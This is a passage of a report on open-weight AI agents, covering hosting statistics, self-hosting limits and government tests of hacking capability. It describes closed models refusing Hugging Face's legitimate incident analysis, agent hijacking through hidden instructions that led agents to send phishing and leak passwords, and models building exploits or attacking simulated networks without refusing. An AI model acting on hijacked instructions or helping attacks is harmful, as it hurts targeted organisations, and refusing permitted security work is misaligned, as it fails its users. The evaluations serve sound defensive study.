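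A hosted service can stop quickly. An export-control suspension took Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, offline for three weeks in June 2026, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). Vercel runs a gateway that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. After Fable 5 came back on 1 July, its daily volume on the gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, although nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before.

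An order of that kind would do less against an open-weight model, because customers of one host can move to another, perhaps abroad, or download the weights. They can also rent a server with AI chips from a cloud company and install the model themselves. The cloud company knows who is paying and how much computing power they use, but it doesn't normally inspect the files. A government can therefore reach self-hosting on rented machines more easily than self-hosting on machines the user owns.

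### What OpenRouter's figures cover

The largest public source of data on hosted use is OpenRouter, a marketplace that Alex Atallah co-founded in 2023. It passes each request to one of more than 80 companies that run models. By default it chooses among them by price and availability, according to *OpenRouterの利用量が1年で20倍超 今も加速する「AI共通API」について私たちが知るべきこと* by the Japanese technology editor 一色. The payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter in August 2026, reportedly for $7.5 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *The rise of the AI marketplace*.

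OpenRouter handled about half a trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 164 trillion a week by late September 2026, according to *The Current State of AI Tokenomics* by Peter Walker, OpenRouter's head of insights. He puts open-weight models at about 60% of the tokens and 26% of the spending, and Chinese models at about two thirds of the open-weight tokens. He also reports that software agents overtook people as the main source of tokens on 6 February 2026.

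The Chinese lead is recent. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter gave them data on just the ten most used open models each month, so the zero means only that no Llama model reached the top ten.

OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, and Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) attributes 111 trillion of them, or at least 53%, to Chinese models. The count is by developer's country and includes closed models, so it doesn't show how much of the usage was of open-weight models.

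All of these figures are shares of one marketplace, OpenRouter. At the time of *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025), it handled a little over a trillion tokens a day, while OpenAI's developer service handled about 8.6 trillion. People who use a marketplace also tend to compare prices and switch, which favours cheap open models. Free offers can distort the totals as well. 一色 mentions reports that a free model from an undisclosed developer reached 17.5 trillion tokens a week within days of its launch in August.

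Token totals also exaggerate how much work agents do, because they count the record of a task again each time the agent rereads it. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 500 tokens of model output and 1,000 tokens of tool results. The model's input over the whole task comes to

20 × 10,000 + 1,500 × (0 + 1 + … + 19) = 485,000 tokens,

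and its output to 10,000. The marketplace records 495,000 tokens. But a host that keeps its intermediate results from one step to the next, which is called caching, has to process only about 29,000 new input tokens and generate the 10,000 of output. Caching is one reason the hosted price can be so low. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which handled about 100 trillion tokens in a single week in early December, cost less than one cent per million input tokens.

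### What Vercel's figures cover

Vercel's gateway is smaller than OpenRouter, and its customers mostly use it for finished applications. Its monthly reports show that open-weight models grew to handle most of the volume within a year. The table combines that August report with Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, and the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, which relays Vercel's figures for the end of 2025 and September.

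| Period | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7% | — |
| April 2026 | 11% | Under 4% |
| June 2026 | 29% | Under 4% |
| July 2026 | 36% | 8.6% |
| August 2026 | 56% | 14% |
| September 2026 | Over 71% | About 23% |

TechCentral.ie reports 13% for April, and Vercel warns that it may revise earlier months, but the rise is far too large for revisions of that size to matter.

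In the August report, Vercel counted only models from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai as open-weight. This left out Qwen, gpt-oss and Nemotron, so the open share of its traffic was probably higher than the table shows. Vercel also valued every request at the developer's list price, so its spending shares are estimates based on those prices. In the September figures, closed-model tokens cost about eight times as much on average as open-model tokens.

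Vercel's data are better than OpenRouter's for judging agent work, because Vercel describes what customers use each model for. Kimi K3 used about twelve times as many tokens per request as K2.5, and by the end of July its requests were as large as those of Claude Opus 4.8, one of Anthropic's strongest closed models. Vercel calls K3 and GLM-5.2 the first open-weight models to take over a meaningful share of work from closed ones. Coding agents are the gateway's largest use by tokens. DeepSeek handled nearly a third of the coding volume in July, but customers still paid for closed models when the work was hard, and Anthropic received more than four fifths of the money.

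Neither company's customers are a fair sample of everyone who uses AI. Banyan Hill cautions that Vercel's figures cover only its own gateway, and a few heavy users can shift a token share substantially. Open-weight models handled 29% of the gateway's tokens in June, but Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production that month.

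### How many hosts a government would have to reach

A rule requiring hosts to stop serving open-weight agents would reach a large and visible amount of use, but the hosts are in several countries. Walker reports that providers headquartered in the United States serve 44% of the tokens that OpenRouter customers use on Chinese-built models. An American order could stop that share directly, but providers based elsewhere serve the rest. The United States could also forbid OpenRouter to pass requests to foreign hosts. Customers would then have to find those hosts and open accounts with them, which many small developers would not bother to do.

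A growing number of hosts serve each model. Walker counted about 330 active endpoints on OpenRouter at the start of 2026 and 1,342 by the autumn. An endpoint is one model at one provider, so there are far fewer companies than endpoints. More than 40 companies offer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A government could write to 80 companies in an afternoon, and those with offices and customers in its territory would probably comply.

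Hosting companies would probably lobby against the rule first. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta led an open letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models, and more than 270 American companies had signed within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. Microsoft sells access to such models. Developers have less control over hosts than governments do, although Moonshot AI's licence requires large hosts to get its agreement before selling access to Kimi K3.

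### What is known about self-hosting

Hosting services count tokens because they bill for them. Self-hosted use isn't billed, so no equivalent record exists and the evidence is indirect. Download counts are a poor measure of both how much a model is used and how many copies exist. This includes the counts that Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, publishes for each model in its library.

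Surveys based on the gateways don't show how many companies run models on their own servers, because those companies have no need to send requests through Vercel. Constellation Research's one-in-eight figure therefore covers enterprises that use open-weight models through the gateway, and would not include a bank that runs GLM-5.2 in its own data centre.

Government use is even harder to see. Some agencies keep sensitive systems air-gapped, or disconnected from outside networks. These systems can run open-weight models but not models that exist only on a company's public servers. In July 2026 the software company Palantir and Nvidia announced that they would build custom open-weight models for American government agencies, according to AI Central. The announcement is evidence of demand, but it doesn't show how many agencies run these models or for what. A government that banned AI agents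 for the public might well exempt its own AI agents.

The best documented case of self-hosting is Hugging Face's response to an intrusion into its systems in July 2026. Closed models refused to help analyse the attack, so the company did the analysis with a quantised version of GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure. The refusals are understandable, because attack records contain the attacker's commands, and a safety system can mistake a request to explain them for a request to repeat them. Self-hosting also let Hugging Face keep its security data in-house.

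None of this work went through a commercial gateway, so figures like OpenRouter's and Vercel's would not include it. The case shows that a company with suitable hardware can run a model of about 750 billion parameters in an emergency without any host's permission. An attacker with similar equipment could do the same. Few companies are as well prepared as Hugging Face, which employs specialists in running open models. Its staff directed the analysis, so this was closer to tool use than to autonomous action, even though Z.ai had built the model for long agent tasks.

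### How size decides where a model can run

The first limit on self-hosting is memory. The table groups some models trained for agent use by the hardware needed to hold them at about four bits per weight.

| Hardware | Models that fit |
|---|---|
| A good laptop or gaming computer | gpt-oss-20b, Muse Glimmer, Qwen4-35B-A3B |
| A desktop built for AI, or one data-centre chip | gpt-oss-120b, Laguna S 2.1, Devstral 2 |
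| Two linked high-memory desktops, or a small server | GLM-5.2, Muse Spark Open |
| A server with many data-centre chips | Ergo, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K3 |

Speed is the second limit. To generate each token, the machine has to read all the active weights from memory, so its top speed is roughly

tokens per second ≈ B / (A × w),

where B is the rate at which it reads memory, A is the number of active weights and w is the size of each weight in bytes. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active weights, which take up 21 gigabytes at half a byte each. A desktop that reads 800 gigabytes a second, about the rate of Apple's fastest desktop chip in 2025, could therefore generate at most 38 tokens a second. Devstral 2 has less than a sixth as many weights, but all 123 billion of them are active, so the same machine would manage only 13. The mixture-of-experts design is what makes very large models usable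 on a desk.

The usual way to run a model such as Muse Spark Open on two linked desktops is to put the first half of its layers on one and the second half on the other. For each token, the first computer runs its layers and sends a few thousand numbers to the second, which finishes the calculation. Each computer holds only half of the model, or about 200 gigabytes at four bits, plus working memory for the conversation. The second computer adds memory but doesn't make the model run faster, because the two take turns.

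Holding Kimi K3 at four bits takes the combined memory of eighteen 80-gigabyte chips. Users can keep part of a model in a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper but slower, and an agent that works overnight doesn't need to be fast. Even so, the strongest open models run mostly in data centres, whoever operates them, and only the smaller models run almost anywhere.

Hosted services are also cheaper because a host processes requests from many customers together, so each pass through the weights produces tokens for all of them. At the 65 cents per million output tokens that DonanımHaber reports for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a day of non-stop output at 38 tokens a second costs about two dollars. That saving is too small to justify buying two computers at thousands of dollars each. People who self-host large models mostly want something a host won't give them, such as privacy, a guarantee that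 the model won't change, or answers that a host's filters would block.

### If every commercial host withdrew

Suppose that every company selling access to open-weight agents stopped on the same day. The share of use that survived would be

s + m(1 − s),

where s is the share that was already private and m is the share of hosted use that then moves to private machines. If both were 5%, about 10% would survive. If a fifth of use was already private and 40% of the rest moved, the answer would be 52%. Since nobody has measured s, and m depends on events that haven't happened, any single figure is a guess. For the large models, between 5% and 20% in the first few months seems most likely.

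The lower end reflects the shortage of suitable machines. If the open-weight traffic on OpenRouter in late September, about 14 trillion tokens a day, had consisted entirely of tasks like the 20-step example, it would have amounted to 28 million tasks a day. Even if a pair of linked desktops could complete 100 of these a day, which is optimistic, replacing the hosts would take about 280,000 pairs. Much of the real traffic goes to cheaper models that need less hardware, and others could still rent or buy the hosts' chips, but the move would take months or years.

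Whether users tried to move to their own machines would depend on what else the rule banned. If closed agents stayed legal, most customers would switch to them, because changing models on Vercel's gateway means editing one line of code. In July, three in four of Vercel's larger customers changed at least a tenth of their mix of models. A true tool-only rule would ban closed agents too. Some customers would then accept supervised tools, and those with the most to gain from autonomy would have a reason to buy hardware.

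The loss would also be uneven. A start-up that sends a million requests a day through a marketplace would have to stop or redesign its product, while a security team or criminal group with its own server would be unaffected. Smaller agents would remain the most widely available, since many people already own a computer that can run them. If every host withdrew the models, most of the usage could therefore end, yet the people who least want their use monitored could still run them.

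## How capable do government and independent tests find these models?

If the commercial hosts withdrew, the largest agent models would remain available mainly on private servers, and the danger they posed there would depend partly on what they can do by themselves. Developers' own scores are a weak guide to this because each company chooses which tests to publish. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), run their own tests. In 2026 they found the strongest open-weight models roughly four to eight months behind the strongest closed ones. That July, one of the open models, Kimi K3, completed a simulated attack on a company network without human help.

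### How the two institutes test a model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the American method in detail. The evaluators downloaded GLM-5.2's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, so no hosting company's filters could affect the results. They used 8-bit weights because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. They repeated two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set the model up correctly. They ran the closed models through the companies' paid services, with the outer safety filters disabled in the capability tests.

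Most of the agent tests ran in the same simple harness with a fixed token budget for each. CAISI counts the budget in weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input.

A 20-step task with 10,000 tokens of output, 29,000 of new input and 485,000 of total input would use about 26,000 weighted tokens. CAISI allowed 500,000 for each software repair and a million for each hacking puzzle, so a model could take well over 20 steps.

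To combine results from many tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method designed for comparing students by their exam answers. It gives each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model succeeds with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, choosing the values that best fit all the results. It then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The lag is roughly how long ago an American model reached the Chinese model's current score.

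AISI, the British institute, uses two kinds of hacking test. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) tested each model on 70 narrow tasks, each covering one skill, such as breaking weak encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks suit a technically minded beginner, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner and eight an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

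The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a whole attack. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. It must complete 32 steps, each of which depends on the one before. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and the evaluators count how many steps it completes.

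### CAISI's findings from DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in text an agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow such instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords.

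Two months later, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though only a modest improvement on DeepSeek-V3.1. It solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws, compared with 36.7% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 65.6% for GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, it matched DeepSeek-V3.1 at 40%, behind OpenAI's much smaller open-weight gpt-oss at 49.5% and GPT-5 at 73.5%.

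The spring 2026 assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro shows how much the choice of benchmarks matters. DeepSeek's own results put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. The list included PortBench, a private test in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in another language.

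The table compares V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with two closed models on CAISI's tests of agent work.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public software repairs) | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (private) | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 39% | 46% | 71% |

V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by 7 points on the public repair test and by 34 on the private one. Developers may train, deliberately or not, on material close to the public tests, in which case V4 Pro will do worse than its public scores suggest on unfamiliar jobs of any difficulty. Or the private test may be harder and so separate strong models better, in which case V4 Pro will fall behind only on hard jobs. V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles is an estimate from a subset of them.

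Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and placed its coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, but scored it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to GPT-5.2, then six months old, and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6, then four months old. CAISI also found it much harder to hijack than the earlier Chinese models, since none of 31 publicly known attacks worked.

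GLM-5.2's safety training was less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the evaluators used a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around safety training). But when they ran it as an agent and asked it to build working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), it never refused in ten tasks. Someone running the model as a hacking agent might therefore not need to remove its safety training first.

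### AISI's measurement of the lag

AISI's July study found a smaller gap than CAISI had found for V4 Pro. On the 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Those two models came out four months before it. V4 Pro performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

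The lag was longer on the cyber range. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11, then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been the strongest closed model at hacking. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or loses track of a long plan. If it is losing track, a better harness might get the same weights further.

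### Kimi K3's results

The British and American evaluators tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, before Moonshot AI published the weights. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. One was ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google Chrome. For each flaw, a model gets the faulty version of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is based on 16 milestones, from reaching or crashing the faulty code up to arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

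*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) scores K3 at 32% and GLM-5.2 at 24%. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20. K3's points therefore came from the lower milestones, which help in analysing a flaw but do not give an attacker full control of the target. CAISI's own report two weeks earlier had scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, so differences of two or three points on this test mean little.

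On The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 finished the range in one of its ten runs. Four closed models had already finished it, the best two in six and seven runs out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access. K3's safety training did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

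Ten runs are too few to show how reliable K3 is. If the runs were independent, one success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. But an attacker can try more than once. At a true rate of 10%, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success, though on a real network each failed attempt could alert the owner.

Irregular, a private security company, reached similar conclusions in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It ran the model on servers it controlled and tested it on three sets of tasks. K3 did well on the narrowest set, often by adapting published attack methods and building its own tools. It was also the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of multistage attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of those tasks, and at the end of 2025 every publicly tested model had scored zero.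 K3 made progress on the hardest set, FrontierCyber, which requires finding new flaws in real products, but solved none of its tasks.

OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra was much stronger on the same tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives it an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierCyber it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but on none of those in the top class.

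### What an attack run costs

Open-weight models are often cheaper to use for hacking than closed models of similar ability. AISI estimates that, at the developers' list prices, a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4 Pro cost $0.28.

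The V4 Pro range run works out to 1.2 cents per million tokens. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens of new input in spring 2026, so the figure is possible only if nearly all the tokens were cached text that the model reread at each step. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its bills may have differed. A criminal group with its own server would pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

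CAISI's cost comparisons are less favourable to open models because it chose cheaper American models as the reference. In 2025 CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance. In 2026 it compared V4 Pro with the small GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Legitimate users can choose either kind of model, but an attacker using a cheap closed model also faces the drawback that its developer can monitor and close the account.

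In November 2026, WIRED reported an experiment by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, which compared an open-weight DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a model OpenAI offers only to approved partners. Vals built two simulated company networks. According to Mediafax, the models had to break into the first through a public website, and in the second they had to break into one company's network to reach another company's systems. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak completed about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek 73%. One attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol.

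The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* adds that the two percentages, 81% for OpenAI's model and 73% for DeepSeek's, are averages over the two tests. In the harder test, OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek's met 21 (68%), so they must have scored about 75% and 78% in the easier one. DeepSeek's model was therefore level or slightly ahead on the simple break-in and well behind on the longer attack. Two simulated networks are a small sample, but AISI also found a larger gap on its range than on its narrow tasks.

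### Why the estimates of the lag differ

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines about 15 hacking benchmarks into one index, and most of them test how well a model builds exploits. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry (October 2026), compares the best open model on that index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, with earlier closed models. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, found open models 5.7 months behind using 291 hacking tasks and ten professional security experts, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

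Measures of general ability tend to give shorter lags. Epoch AI's main index, which covers many kinds of task, gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, and an earlier Epoch AI figure was three months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months by fitting a trend to data from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task a model can finish. Hugging Face's autumn survey put Chinese models two to five months behind closed ones, according to 凤凰网's headline.

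| Source | What the comparison covers | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Five fields, some private tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Narrow hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | 32-step cyber range | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Hacking tasks of different lengths | Several | 5.7 months |
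| Lee and Barry | Hacking, mainly exploits | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average of leaders | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |

Much of the spread in estimated lags comes from differences between the tests. Lags are longer on long attacks and private questions than on short tasks and public benchmarks. The long tests are more relevant to a rule about agents, because a model that solves isolated puzzles but stalls partway through a long attack still needs a person to get it further.

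CAISI and AISI tested each model soon after its release, when open models' lag behind closed ones is smallest. If the next strong open model comes three months later and closed models keep improving steadily, the lag grows by about three months before it shrinks again. The average lag over time is therefore longer than the lag measured at release.

It is also hard to assign a lag to a date. *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, which crossed the same threshold 4.3 months apart. That figure could describe the gap in September 2024, when o1-preview appeared, or in January 2025, when R1 caught up. In January, open models had just matched an old closed model, but nobody yet knew how long they would take to match the newest one. The first model to cross a threshold has also often been lucky on that test. Because evaluators usually test more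 closed models than open ones, this can make closed models look further ahead than they are.

The difference in ability that a lag in months represents also depends on how fast the leading models are improving. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). At that rate, a model four months behind can handle tasks about 55% as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind about 36% as long. Under AISI's previous estimate of an eight-month doubling time, those figures would be 71% and 55%.

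Progress has also come in jumps. Epoch AI puts Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model from Anthropic, about seven months ahead of the trend on its hacking index. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind the closed models of February, but it scored 21% on ExploitBench, against 57% for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been offering to selected partners since April. GLM-5.2's short lag is therefore weak evidence of how soon open models will match Mythos Preview. AISI gives the same warning about its own figures.

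Mozilla's trend suggests that open models are catching up, with the length of tasks they can complete doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, the 4.4-month lag would disappear in about 11 months. But Help Net Security reports that METR's own estimate for closed models is a doubling every 4.2 months, and at that rate catching up would take nearly five years. Because the forecast depends almost entirely on which doubling time is right, it is weak evidence that open models will catch up.

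### Limits of the tests

The Last Ones is easier than a real attack in several ways. The simulated network has no human defenders or defensive software, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. The designers also planted a route through the network, so there is always a solution for a persistent model to find. A real intruder must also get into the network first. K3's one completed run is good evidence that it can link many steps together, but not that it could successfully attack a company with a competent security team.

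Other choices may make the open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not specially tune them for best performance and says it probably underestimated them slightly. Larger budgets can also improve results a great deal. When Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens per task instead of two million, the length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder. CAISI's fixed budgets make the comparison fair, but an attacker has no reason to stay within them.

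CAISI also tested the closed models with their outer safety filters off, a form the public cannot use. This is the right comparison for measuring how far open developers are behind. But it exaggerates how much more a criminal can do with a closed model than with an open one, because the public versions of closed models block some hacking work and the company can close the criminal's account.

The American evaluators have a national interest in the comparison. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs them to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the 2025 results by declaring that "American AI dominates". The evaluation also measured how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives. But it is not obvious which way this interest would bias the results. A department that wants to sell American AI would want Chinese models to lag far behind, while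 one that wants support for restricting those models would want them to look dangerous.

There is little sign that it distorted the hacking results. CAISI and AISI separately found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6, and their results for K3 are consistent with Irregular's. The US and UK governments are close partners, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a Chinese laboratory would be. But Epoch found a longer lag, which also suggests that CAISI did not exaggerate the gap in hacking.

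The government tests of Chinese models also predate Kimi K3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Amazon's Ergo. Until outsiders test those three, the evidence of their abilities will come mainly from their developers' claims.

### AISI's hardest range and the forecast for 2027

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December 2026, AISI reported that two closed OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not interrupt. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

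Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does sensitive research. It has endpoint protection, software that watches each machine for signs of attack, and nobody planted an attack route through it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* reports that the models started on one machine with no passwords and had to obtain the stored password data of the research section's administrator. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

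The conditions still favoured the attacker. No human defenders watched for the intrusion, and AISI had switched off an important Windows protection because it did not work in the simulation. A faulty router setting also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so in effect they began inside the network. OpenAI's usual safeguards were also off.

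Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on computer security, put the open-weight lag at four to six months and concluded that "Astra-comparable cyber capabilities will likely become available in open models during 2027", as Help Net Security reports. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so Haigh's lag would put the first comparable open model between January and March 2027. CAISI's eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro would put it in May.

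Results on The Last Ones, a hacking range, give some support to this forecast. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed their leap in hacking ability in April 2026, and K3 completed the range about three months later. But K3 finished only one run in ten, compared with six in ten for Mythos Preview, so open models may match Astra only occasionally at first, and reliably some months later.

The forecast also depends on whether developers are willing to publish such a model. Moonshot AI removed hacking data from K3.1 Pro's further training, DeepSeek has set safety conditions for releasing its strongest models, and Alibaba kept its largest model closed. An open-weight developer could therefore match Astra in 2027 and keep the weights private.

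## Has any released model crossed a danger threshold or been used in a recorded attack?

A danger threshold is a capability level, set by a developer or government, above which extra safeguards or limits on release apply. No developer is known to have published the weights of a model that it rated above its own threshold at release. Hackers have used open-weight models in real attacks, but no public report confirms that such a model carried out a whole attack by itself. The lack of known cases is only slightly reassuring, because many developers of open-weight agents publish no thresholds, and misuse on private machines leaves few records.

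### How developers and governments set thresholds

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies on severe risks. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes these policies as nested if-then commitments. If a model crosses a stated capability level, the developer must apply specified safeguards, and at a high enough level the developer may not release the model publicly. Nearly all the published policies set such levels for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

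The table paraphrases the main levels. OpenAI's come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, and Meta's from its original 2025 framework. Meta updated that framework in April 2026, according to its announcement *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

| Framework | Level | What puts a model there |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | It could help a novice make a known biological or chemical weapon, or automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
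| OpenAI | Critical | It could help an expert create a highly dangerous new biological threat, or break into many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Anthropic | CB-1 | It could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic | CB-2 | It could significantly help a skilled team make new weapons far more destructive than any past catastrophe |
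| Meta | High risk | It would help significantly with a catastrophic attack but not be enough to carry one out |
| Meta | Critical risk | It would uniquely enable such an attack |
| EU AI Act | Systemic risk | Its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, or the European Commission designates it |

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level, and it also requires them during development at the Critical level. Under its original framework, Meta would not release a high-risk model until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate, and it would stop developing a critical-risk model.

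The company levels depend on whom the model helps. A model could give a novice a lot of help and an experienced virologist none, so it might reach OpenAI's High but stay far below Anthropic's CB-2. Zhang argues that developers often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague, and proposes that they state the attacker's skills, knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time before testing.

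It is also hard to show that a model is below a threshold. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe. In February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction, and it warned that ruling this out might soon become impossible. A company that sells access can add safeguards as a precaution and relax them later if they prove unnecessary, but an open-weight developer has to decide before release.

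The EU's category is easier to apply because it starts from the amount of computation. For a language model, a common approximation is

training operations ≈ 6 × A × T,

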